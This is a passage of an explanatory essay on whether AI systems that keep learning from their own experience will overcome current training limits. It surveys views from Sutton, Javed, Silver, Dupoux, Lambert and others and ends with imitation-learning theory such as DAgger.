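# Learning while acting: whether AI systems that keep learning from their own experience will overcome today's training limits

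## What does it mean for an AI system to learn while it acts?

An AI system learns while it acts if the results of its own actions change what it does later, without an engineer rebuilding it in between. Most AI systems learn first and act afterwards. A developer trains the system on a large body of data, tests it and puts it to use, after which the part that stores what it has learned no longer changes. People and animals learn while they act, as a child does when learning to walk.

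Some researchers expect future systems to learn while they act. David Silver and Richard Sutton, for example, predicted in 2025 that AI would come to learn mostly from its own experience. Others think the current approach, with some extensions, will be enough. The debate is hard to follow without some vocabulary, partly because people use "continual learning" for practices that are engineered very differently.

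### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The network is a very long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those operations. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Whatever the network has learned is stored in the weights.

Developers rarely publish their full training process, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents every stage for six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has nominally 375 billion weights. In the first stage, pretraining, it trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it synthetic. At each point the network predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight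 slightly to make that token more likely. This stage uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. The model then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including longer documents and records of AI agents at work.

The team then trained five copies of the model by reinforcement learning, each in its own domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment (a sealed-off computer, a search engine, a simulated user), a verifier scores the outcome, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The team merged the five copies into one set of weights, which takes a few minutes, and addressed the remaining weaknesses by training on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days of running time, and training on demonstrations took 8.6. Anthropic (2026), the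 company behind the Claude models, publishes far less detail but describes the same outline of pretraining on large datasets followed by substantial post-training.

After release, a model's weights do not change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers that the weights behind a given model name will stay the same and that any updated version will have a new name. Behaviour can still shift a little because the company changes the servers and safety filters around the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. If the user has allowed it, the conversation may become part of the training data for a different model months later.

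A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because it also responds to its context, which is all the text in front of it at the moment: instructions, the conversation so far, and any files it has opened. A model shown three examples of an unfamiliar format will usually produce a fourth. This is called in-context learning. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities it gives to its possible next moves, where θ stands for the weights and c for the context. For a given design of network, experience can change later behaviour only through θ or c.

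### The loop of acting and learning

An agent is a system that acts. An agent that learns from acting repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action, receives feedback, and updates itself. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. When the feedback is a number that scores the result, that number is the reward.

A commercial example makes both terms concrete. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to stop such a model from pestering people. Say a suggestion should appear only if the user has at least a one-in-four chance of accepting it. Set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1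 − p), which comes to p − 0.25. That is positive exactly when p is above a quarter. So a policy that maximises reward will keep quiet when its guess is poor, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated.)

Most tasks take many actions, and the reward may come late. The usual goal is therefore to maximise the expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

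It matters a good deal who produced the data. On-policy data come from the current version of the policy being trained. The method that Jackson and colleagues use is mathematically valid only on such data. Once an update changes the policy, earlier records describe the choices of a policy that no longer exists, so the company has to give users the new version to collect new data. Passive data are records of behaviour that the learner did nothing to influence. Pretraining text is entirely passive because none of it resulted from the network's own actions. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the two cases with an experiment in which an active agent learns as it plays, while a passive agent trains on the same batches of data in the same order but never influences them through its own choices.

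Offline training uses data gathered beforehand and finishes before the system goes into use. Online learning updates a system from data that arrive while it is acting, whether or not the internet is involved. Researchers commonly count an agent as learning online if it interacts with any environment, even a simulated one, instead of a finite recorded dataset. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) follows that usage.

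By this standard, the K2 pipeline already contains online learning, because the model acts, gets a score and changes during the reinforcement-learning stage. But engineers choose the environments and design the scores, and the learning stops before customers use the model. Merging learning and acting mostly means continuing a loop that developers already know how to run while the model is used in the real world.

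The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik would go further and remove engineers from the learning process. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), they write that learning in current AI is "outsourced" to human experts, and that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". Engineers and data scientists collect, format and curate different kinds of data, and use each to train the next component of the model, with a measure of success designed for each step. They propose instead an agent that gets its data by watching the world and acting in it, with an internal controller that determines when it does each. They model this on a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, watch another child use it, follow an adult's instructions or stop and daydream, and who switches between these without anyone scheduling the change.

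That last phrase is right about weights and too strong about whole systems, which can carry a surprising amount from one day to the next in their context. (The alternative, for its part, is so far a blueprint, as the three say themselves.)

### A coding assistant on Monday and on Friday

Suppose a company uses a coding assistant, an agent built on a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. The company wrote its own build system, the scripts that turn source code into a working program, and never documented it. On Monday a developer asks the assistant to fix a bug. The usual build command fails with an error about a missing file. After a dozen attempts, the assistant discovers that a script in an unrelated folder has to run first, and that the script works only with an old version of the compiler. It fixes the bug. On Friday a colleague asks for a different fix in the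 same code.

If nothing carries over, the dozen failures happen again. It makes no difference how cleverly the assistant reasoned on Monday: as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, stress in their survey of the field, extra computation on a single query usually leaves the system as it was once the query is over. What counts is persistence. The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a test of whether agents improve over a series of work assignments, write it as an update rule:

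(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is again the weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them (notes, saved procedures), e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that turns the old state into the new one. A system may change θ, s, or both, and it may do so every second or twice a year.

**Changing only the notes.** Many coding assistants carry knowledge forward this way today. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with an empty context, into which the software loads two kinds of notes, according to Anthropic's documentation. People write one kind, in a file the whole team can share, and the model writes the other for itself as it works. So on Friday the assistant could read a line about the script and the compiler and get the build right at the first attempt, with the same weights it had on Monday. But the model's own notes stay on one machine, so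 the colleague at the other desk would not have them, and the model is meant to leave out anything it can work out from the code, including debugging fixes. It is safer for a person to put the build command in the shared file, as the documentation recommends. Notes take effect at once, and anyone can read or delete them, but they take up space in the context and the model may fail to follow them. Transformer compares the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his own skin.

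**Updating the weights in batches.** Cursor also makes a coding agent called Composer, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains it on its own use. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests to catch anything that got worse, and releases the result. One cycle takes about five hours; for Tab it takes under two. Most other developers release a new model every few months. At Cursor's pace the assistant could go through some nineteen versions between Monday and Friday, and it would probably still not know about the script. One company's odd build system makes up a tiny share of the data, and an update that has to suit every user will mostly pick up habits that help many of them, such as looking for setup scripts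 before trying to build. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would change that. Between releases, each version's weights are as fixed as any other model's.

**Updating the weights after every step.** This comes closest to what animals seem to do, and the clearest accounts of it are from robotics. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, study simulated robots that go on learning after their initial training. An ordinary method collects a batch of b steps and then updates. A streaming method sets b to 1: it updates after each step, from that step alone. The signal it learns from is

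δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the system's own estimate of the reward still to come, s is the situation before the step (not the stored notes of the earlier formula), s′ the situation after it, and r the reward just received. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the weights move to make that action more likely.

A coding assistant that worked like this would have changed a dozen times by Monday lunchtime. On Friday it would run the script first without consulting a note, much as an experienced employee does without remembering who told her to. The company would need its own weights, or at least a small set of extra weights on top of a shared model. Mirtaheri and colleagues train extra weights of this kind in their experiments, though they update them after each round of sixteen attempts, so not quite at every step.

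Updating after a single step is risky because one step is poor evidence. If the build worked on the thirteenth attempt only because a server had come back up, the update strengthens whatever irrelevant command the assistant typed just before. Vitchutripop and colleagues warn that large updates from a noisy signal can make the policy collapse, while overly cautious ones teach it nothing. Even a sound update can erase older abilities as the network learns new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

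Whether notes count as learning depends partly on how the word is defined. Transformer uses it only for changes to the weights. The CLE Team accept changes to either weights or stored notes, provided the system gets better at later tasks and keeps the useful abilities it had. Theirs is the more practical definition of continual learning, because a company using the system cares about how well it does later tasks.

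### Two alleged gaps

People who want learning and acting to merge tend to have two complaints about present systems. One concerns data efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or number of attempts. They say current systems need vastly more text than any child hears, and far more practice than a person would, to reach a comparable level. They hope that a learner that acts can seek out the example it is missing, whereas a passive one has to wait for it to turn up in other people's records. For example, an assistant that is unsure which compiler a script needs can try both and see which works. Dupoux and colleagues do not expect action alone to fix the problem. They call trial-and-error learning notoriously wasteful of attempts, and look for savings in combining it with learning by observation.

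The other complaint is that current systems pursue only what a prompt or a training reward sets for them and do not seek out things to learn. The assistant found the script because a bug stood in its way, and it stopped once its task was finished. A curious new employee might have spent a slow afternoon reading through the build folder just to see how it worked. The usual proposal is intrinsic motivation, a reward that the learner generates for itself, for instance when an observation differs from its prediction or when its predictions improve. Solving the first problem would not solve this one, because a system could update its weights after every command, learn a great deal from each, and still do nothing until somebody typed a request. Nor would motivation alone make learning efficient, since a system that explored the whole codebase unasked might still need a thousand tries to learn anything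 from what it found.

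## Who expects learning and acting to merge, and who thinks it unnecessary?

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that AI systems should get better at a job by doing it. They disagree about whether this requires a new kind of system whose weights never stop changing, or whether a language model with better notes and plenty of practice before release is enough. Those who want a new kind of system also disagree, mainly about how much it should learn from humans.

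### Running out of things to copy

David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped found the field and won the 2024 Turing Award for that work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human writing good enough to improve a strong language model. Even with more writing, models that learn by imitating it would still be limited, because human records don't contain theorems that nobody has thought of. Silver and Sutton want data that improve as the learner improves, and the obvious source is the learner's own interaction with the world.

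Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach a medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But mathematics is an easy case, because a proof checker can verify a proof instantly and reliably, and very little outside mathematics and code can be checked that way. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this, writing that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded in chess, Go and video games but never made the leap from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They think agents that can operate computers will now make that leap possible.

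The agent they have in mind would learn from a single stream of experience that lasts for years, whereas a chatbot typically carries little over from one conversation to the next. A health assistant connected to someone's watch could follow their sleep and diet for months, adjust its advice as trends appear, and accept a step that has no immediate benefit but helps later. Besides conversing, the agent could act by running code, pointing a telescope or moving a robotic arm in a laboratory. Its reward would come from measured results, such as resting heart rate, rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. It would plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what its actions will lead to. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, the assistant would predict the effect on the user's heart rate and sleep, and it would correct the model once the results came in.

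They argue that planning needs this contact with the world because today's models reason in words, in a style learned from people. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past both views by running experiments, so a machine that only imitates human thinking stays at whatever stage people had reached.

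That works against pure imitation, but developers no longer rely on imitation alone, as the reinforcement-learning stage of the K2 models shows. Silver and Sutton may well be right that progress "driven solely by supervised learning from human data" is slowing, but this is little evidence about models trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning.

The paper is also less radical than it sounds, though Sutton has since taken a stricter position. Its section on planning lets a language model do part of the work, and a footnote allows an agent to adapt "by any means", including in-context learning with fixed weights. By that standard, a coding assistant that rereads notes it wrote days earlier is already learning from experience in a small way.

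### A world too big to learn in advance

The harder line rests on what Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. Javed wrote it up as a paper, and the two of them explained it in 2026 in Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm. It goes like this:

1. The world contains many other agents, each roughly as complicated as the learner, so the world is vastly more complex than any one agent. (Two copies of the largest AI system in existence could not fully model each other, Javed points out, since neither has room to spare.)
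2. An agent therefore has to approximate the world, and the approximation will be severe.
3. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.
4. When the agent goes somewhere new, its old approximation becomes a poor one, so it has to learn again. There is always somewhere new.

Suppose the world is the curve y = x², and the agent can store only two numbers, the slope and height of a straight line. Near x = 1, its best line is y = 2x − 1. If it moves to x = 3, that line predicts 5, but the correct value is 9. The agent now needs the line y = 6x − 9, which is equally far off at x = 1. No single line fits the whole curve, so the agent has to keep adjusting its line as it moves.

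The natural objection is that a bigger agent, with room for three numbers, could store the curve itself and never learn again. Sutton and Javed answer that no added capacity would let an agent store the real world this way. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes that answer more rigorous. Earlier formal versions of the hypothesis put an explicit cap on the agent's capacity, which looks arbitrary and conflicts with the hope of making agents larger. The paper instead places the agent inside its environment, so that it is constrained however large it grows. This answers the objection in theory, but what matters in practice is how fast a very large fixed approximation goes out of date in an ordinary office, which can't be worked out from this kind of theoretical argument.

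A second gap is that the argument shows something in the agent has to keep changing, but not that it has to be the weights. Sutton applied the argument to jobs when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that people become useful at work by learning about their particular part of the world, such as what their clients like as opposed to what average people like, and that nobody could have taught them all of it beforehand. That seems right, but an assistant could keep facts like a client's preferences in a file.

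Javed has a better example in favor of updating weights. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of where their own limbs are, and at first cannot walk because they had relied on it to do so. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. It is hard to see how a note would have helped them, since they already knew what had happened and needed to replace a skill that had been reliable for decades. Sutton and Javed have a strong case if jobs often require that sort of relearning, but not if jobs mostly require new facts.

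### The quarrel over synthetic data

The big world hypothesis also explains why Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Developers, including the K2 team, already use a lot of this machine-generated data. Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that using it might be the kind of general method that turns computing power into ability.

Javed objects that humans still decide which synthetic data are worth having. He asks who would generate the data if every engineer at the big laboratories went on holiday. To train a drone to find its way by echolocation, like a bat, a developer would have to hire experts who already understood the problem to work out what the training data should look like. A drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them. Sutton objects that the data will be wrong, because a small program produces a small world, which leaves out the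 wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking.

Huang replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and that it works well. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator, and how many times they had to drive, find a mismatch between the simulator and the road, and fix it. He would prefer the agent to learn a simulator from its own experience, because the agent can then correct the simulator whenever a prediction fails.

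On this view, simulators built by people work when someone can pay for them, so the dispute becomes one about cost and coverage. The holiday test may also stop supporting Javed's position. If models become good at choosing and checking the training data for their successors, the engineers can go on holiday. Sutton's objection about small worlds would still apply, since a model that invents data about motor wear without ever running a motor is still guessing.

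### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build the alternative. Its programme goes back to *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which lists twelve research steps. The plan favours methods that work the same way at every moment, with no special training phase. An agent can learn slowly about parts of its environment that look stable, and faster once they start to change.

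Sutton thinks the second step, deep networks that can go on learning, matters almost more than any other because it would unlock the rest. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and expects his algorithm, continual backpropagation, to be part of the cure. The other steps are largely about abstractions. People planning a flight to another city think about airports and tickets, not muscle movements, and the agent would have to discover useful units like these for itself. MuZero and Dreamer, which Dupoux, LeCun and Malik cite, learn a model of the world and plan with it in games. Sutton therefore overstates when he says the field has essentially no examples of such systems, as he half admits while saying it. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done this with abstractions the system discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

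The long-range target is a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more power than that. Sutton reasons that computing doubles in efficiency every 18 months and so becomes about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, which means a system that used 2,000 watts today would be on track to use 20 by then. His arithmetic is right for ten years, but over five years, the early end of the range they mention, the gain is only about tenfold.

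Fortune (2026) reported that Silver was leaving DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a three-month-old company where he had become a director in January. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation."

This goes well beyond the paper Silver wrote with Sutton, in which AlphaProof starts from human proofs and the coming era combines self-discovery with the breadth that human data made possible. It also goes beyond Oak Lab. Javed says he has no quarrel with pretraining, however much of it there is, and objects only when the learning stops afterwards. (He does doubt that today's models can be converted. His algorithms have to learn *how* to learn while they are learning everything else, so he would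 train a new model from the beginning.)

The two companies may also differ on simulators. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that means a world built by engineers, all of Sutton and Javed's objections to synthetic data apply to it. But an investor's announcement is weak evidence about a research plan, and Silver may have something less conventional in mind.

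### Learning by watching as well as doing

Dupoux and colleagues also want learning to continue after release, but they don't share Sutton's dissatisfaction with passive data. They divide learning into System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting.

System A takes an observation x from some body of data D, hides part of it, and learns to predict the hidden part, x_tar, from the part left visible, x_in. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

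E_{x∼D} [ L( f_θ(x_in), x_tar ) ]

where f_θ(x_in) is the prediction and L measures how wrong it is. Pretraining a language model is one case. An infant who becomes better at the sounds of her native language between six and twelve months, and worse at foreign ones, may be another. System A copes well with huge amounts of data and finds abstract categories that turn out to be useful for other tasks. Its weaknesses are visible in the formula, where nothing the learner does has any effect on D, so somebody has to choose the data for it. Because it never intervenes, it also has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

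System B is reinforcement learning and related methods, and the human example is learning to walk. Babies roll and crawl before they walk, and at first they don't try to copy how adults move. Such a learner can learn from rare or late rewards and find solutions that nobody has shown it. But it needs many attempts and a well-defined reward, and it struggles when there are many possible actions. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that robotics or animation involves roughly 200 to 300 independent movements. Even if each of 200 joints had only three positions, there would be about 10⁹⁵ possible postures, far too many to search by trying them at random.

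The two systems can make up for each other's weaknesses. System A can reduce a stream of pixels to the few facts that matter. In one cited experiment, an agent that played Atari games from such a learned summary did as well as one that received a hand-coded description of the game. System A can also provide a world model that lets System B simulate actions before taking them, and System A's prediction errors can serve as a reward for exploring. System B's actions, such as turning the head, picking up an object or pulling a lever, give System A better data, including data that reveal what causes what.

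Imitation requires understanding what someone else did and working out how to do it with a different body. A child who copies her father opening a jar, for example, has to do it with smaller hands. Robotics researchers often avoid this second problem by having a person steer the robot directly, which gives them the right motor commands but limits how many skills they can add.

Sutton is closer to Dupoux and colleagues on this point than he seems. He denies that imitation is a basic form of animal learning, but he accepts that prediction is, and System A is a predictor. They disagree more about how long it will take. Sutton says true continual learning is within reach, and he and Silver wrote that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Dupoux and colleagues, whose design also needs a controller to switch between the two systems, think fully autonomous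 learners of broad scope are "probably decades away".

### Language models as a starting point

Patel agrees with Sutton that learning and acting will merge, but asked him several times why such a system could not start from a language model. The model would provide a prior, a decent first guess at how to approach a problem, and experience would improve on it.

Sutton denied that a language model provides a first guess. He argued that a guess must be able to turn out true or false, and that in a conversation the model gets no signal about whether it said the right thing. In his view, it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen to it next, and it does not change when a user's reply is unexpected. Patel objected that models often notice a mistake halfway through a problem and start again, and that a model that won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the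 goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that the model had a goal in that case, but thought mathematics was special because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

Sutton's account is a fair description of pretraining, but it does not fit reinforcement learning, which does give the model feedback on whether it did the right thing. His complaint that the weights stop changing in response to surprises after release still holds. That is an objection to ending training at release, and it does not settle how training should begin.

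Pressed further, Sutton gave a different reason, saying that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but always has been in practice. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers grow attached to methods that rely on human knowledge, and that methods that make better use of more computing power then overtake those. Javed adds that a new approach will perform worse before it performs better, which a company with a product to sell can't easily accept. These are claims about how researchers and companies behave, and a laboratory could refute them by succeeding.

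Patel later answered at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. His main example is two DeepMind programs that play Go. AlphaZero, which started from scratch, was better than AlphaGo, which started from human games, but both were superhuman, so the human games had not kept AlphaGo from reaching that level. He also borrows a comparison of human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. And he points out that no one could have trained a model to win Olympiad gold by reinforcement learning from scratch.

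Some arithmetic shows why he is probably right about that. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then learning whether it succeeded gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. When p is one half, that is a full bit. When p is one in a thousand, it is about 0.011 bits, and for a network that types random symbols at an Olympiad problem it is as good as zero. Imitation raises p to the point where practice starts to teach something. AlphaZero could do without it because it played against itself, and an opponent of your own strength keeps the chance of winning near one half. Few tasks outside games come with an opponent like that. This looks like the hardest problem for Ineffable's plan, and it may be why the plan needs a specially built world.

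The same calculation counts against present methods, as Patel admits. Even a well-prepared model gets only about a bit from the final result of an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, while an animal learns from everything it notices along the way. Sutton likewise said that reward is a small part of what an agent learns from, and that most of its world model comes from seeing what happens. Patel would like to add this kind of learning to language models, perhaps by giving a model a tool to fine-tune itself and rewarding it when the fine-tuning helps. He is unsure whether this would work, and researchers he knows have told him that the simplest version, training the model on everything it observes, does not work well. He also expects that if language models reach human-level general intelligence first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's design.

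Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is somewhere between the two. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, from which Kellogg (2025) posted extracts, he said the idea of a machine that already knows everything had "overshot the target", since humans know rather little and rely on continual learning. He pictured a superintelligent 15-year-old, very eager but not at all knowledgeable, who goes out to learn a job. He also said current models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and that making them a hundred times larger would make a difference but not transform what they can do. He thinks something important is missing, but he would not describe his company's ideas for supplying it.

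A week later, Patel (2025) noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the laboratories were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if a system that learns like a person were close, because such a system could learn Excel on the job. The spending suggests that the laboratories were not counting on such a system soon. It is weaker evidence about what they believed possible, since a company with customers to keep will pay for Excel training this year even if it expects to discard it next year.

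### The case that language models will do

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the worry that models don't learn on the job is misplaced. He was answering an earlier essay by Patel, who had spent more than a hundred hours on tools to tidy his podcast transcripts and pick clips. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. It bothered him more that they stayed at five, because he couldn't give them the kind of feedback that makes a human assistant better by the second month.

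In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), on his site Interconnects, Lambert calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He says nobody gives models the context a human assistant would have. All his writing on the site came to about 500,000 tokens by one model's estimate, which would already fit into some models' context, but he had never tried putting it there. He bets that a model given every post, tagged by topic and by how well it did, could easily make useful suggestions. He expects longer contexts, better retrieval and more computing power to produce something that looks just like continual learning, although it works differently inside. He predicted better handling of context in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

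Lambert's argument is strongest where the assistant lacks information. It less clearly answers Patel's complaint, which was about judgement. An editor who has read every past transcript may still not recognise a good clip, and usually learns to by choosing some bad ones and being told so. Lambert would reply that performance figures for past clips provide that feedback, and that models are good at drawing conclusions from the information they are given. He accepts that work such as new biological research requires skills that no body of text contains, and he expects models to learn those through reinforcement learning in training. He also doubts that his kind of continual learning would lead to what AI leaders call superintelligence.

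The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, makes the more modest claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. That claim is compatible with Sutton's view of what intelligence requires.

Leaders at the large laboratories have sounded relaxed about continual learning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that it "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Whether he was right depends almost entirely on what counts as "satisfying". Anthropic's released models still have fixed weights, so the company has not solved continual learning in Sutton's sense in its products, though a coding agent that keeps notes on a project is a fair start in Lambert's sense.

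Other researchers think the goal is further away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, guessed that it would take "three or four or five" more big papers. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn from that experience without overwriting what it already knew. Few available systems attempt the first two. Andrew Lampinen, in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), thinks the field spent years on the wrong problems, but he still counts continual learning among the areas where humans are furthest ahead.

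### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this disagreement is about definitions, such as whether notes count as learning or whether next-token prediction counts as a goal, but some of it is about facts.

One question is whether a model with fixed weights and complete records of a job improves over months as a good employee does. Lambert expects customers to see no difference. Sutton and Javed expect the model to fall behind, and their reasoning suggests it would do so more in jobs where an old habit has become wrong than in jobs where a new fact has turned up.

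Another question is whether a large network can learn from one user's experience without damaging what it has already learned. Javed accepts that Cursor's models learn continually, but he wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other users. If developers can add this ability to existing language models, Patel's route is possible and Oak Lab's fresh start looks unnecessary. If the ability requires a network trained from the beginning to keep learning, the large laboratories face a more awkward choice.

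It also matters whether human data give a system only a temporary advantage or have a lasting influence on its behavior. Results in Go suggest a temporary advantage, but Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. Ineffable is the most direct test, since it proposes to leave out human data. Another question is how much more a system learns from examples it seeks out than from examples it is given. Much of the design proposed by Dupoux and colleagues depends on the answer.

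None of these would settle whether AI systems will ever pursue learning as a goal in itself. In Silver and Sutton's joint proposal, the user still sets the goal. For example, a user might say they want to get fitter, and the agent would work out which measurements to improve. Separately, Sutton told Patel that the agent should also be rewarded for understanding its environment better. Lambert, by contrast, wants a tool that adds to what people can do, and he is content for it to wait for instructions.

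## Does choosing its own actions let a learner need less data?

Recordings of a good driver almost never show what to do when the car is halfway onto the verge, because good drivers rarely end up there. A learner who is driving soon makes that mistake and can learn how to recover from it. This is the simplest reason to expect that a learner that chooses its own actions will need less data, and there is a proof of it for imitation learning.

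### How copying goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two ways of training a policy to imitate an expert over a task of T steps. Each step carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The usual way is to record the expert and train the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Suppose the learner predicts wrongly with probability ε, a rate that holds only for situations the expert got into. A mistake while acting may then put the learner in a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it receives the full penalty at every step from then on.

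The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it spoils that step and all T − t steps after it. Adding up over all the steps, the expected extra cost is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is never more than εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum comes to about 5 and the simpler bound to 10. Put another way, the learner slips on about one drive in ten, typically around halfway, and loses the remaining fifty steps. If each mistake had cost only the step it happened on, the total would have been 0.1.

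The worst case can happen. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a model gets the correct previous output as its input during training, but only its own previous output at test time. Their formula for this problem gives about 4.7 mistakes per hundred steps at this error rate.

Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets the missing examples by letting the learner drive:

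1. Record the expert, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

If the final policy errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the example above, this limit is 0.1 when u is 1 and 0.5 when u is 5. If a single mistake sends the car off a cliff, u is about as large as T and the advantage disappears. The full guarantee adds a constant and needs more rounds as uT grows. The comparison also slightly favours DAgger, because a network that has to handle verges as well as roads may have a higher ε. In tests on a kart-racing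 game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

The learner in DAgger makes its own mistakes and needs an expert to correct them, but it doesn't choose its actions to gather information.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that much of the T² factor, which had seemed inherent to learning from recordings, came from the older analysis, which holds ε fixed as T grows. But a longer recording contains more information about the expert, and if one network handles every step, it can learn from all of that information. So ε can fall as T rises.

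Foster and colleagues therefore bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere on the drive. With n recordings, that chance is at most about log|Π|/n, whatever the value of T, where |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent. A learner that departs can do worse than the expert by at most T, so its expected shortfall is at most about T·log|Π|/n. This bound grows in proportion to T, as DAgger's does. With 10,000 recordings and log|Π| = 10, the chance of a departure is at most about 0.001 per drive, and the expected shortfall on a hundred-step task is at most about 0.1, compared with a bound of 10 under the older analysis.

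To get this result, the learner has to train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models already train this way. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's shortfall for a given number of recordings did not grow as they made the task longer. The results for text generation were similar but messier. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this result in the worst case.

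The result holds only if the network can represent the expert exactly, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and all steps share one set of weights. If each step has its own policy, the T² dependence returns. The first condition is the most likely to fail in practice. For example, if a driver acts on what she sees in a mirror outside the camera's view, a policy that receives only the camera's images can't reproduce what she does. Foster and colleagues think the benefits practitioners report from interaction are probably real, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

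### When the dataset stops one question short

Imitation requires an expert who already knows what to do. If the learner has to work that out from rewards, interaction can reduce the data needed by far more than a factor of T.

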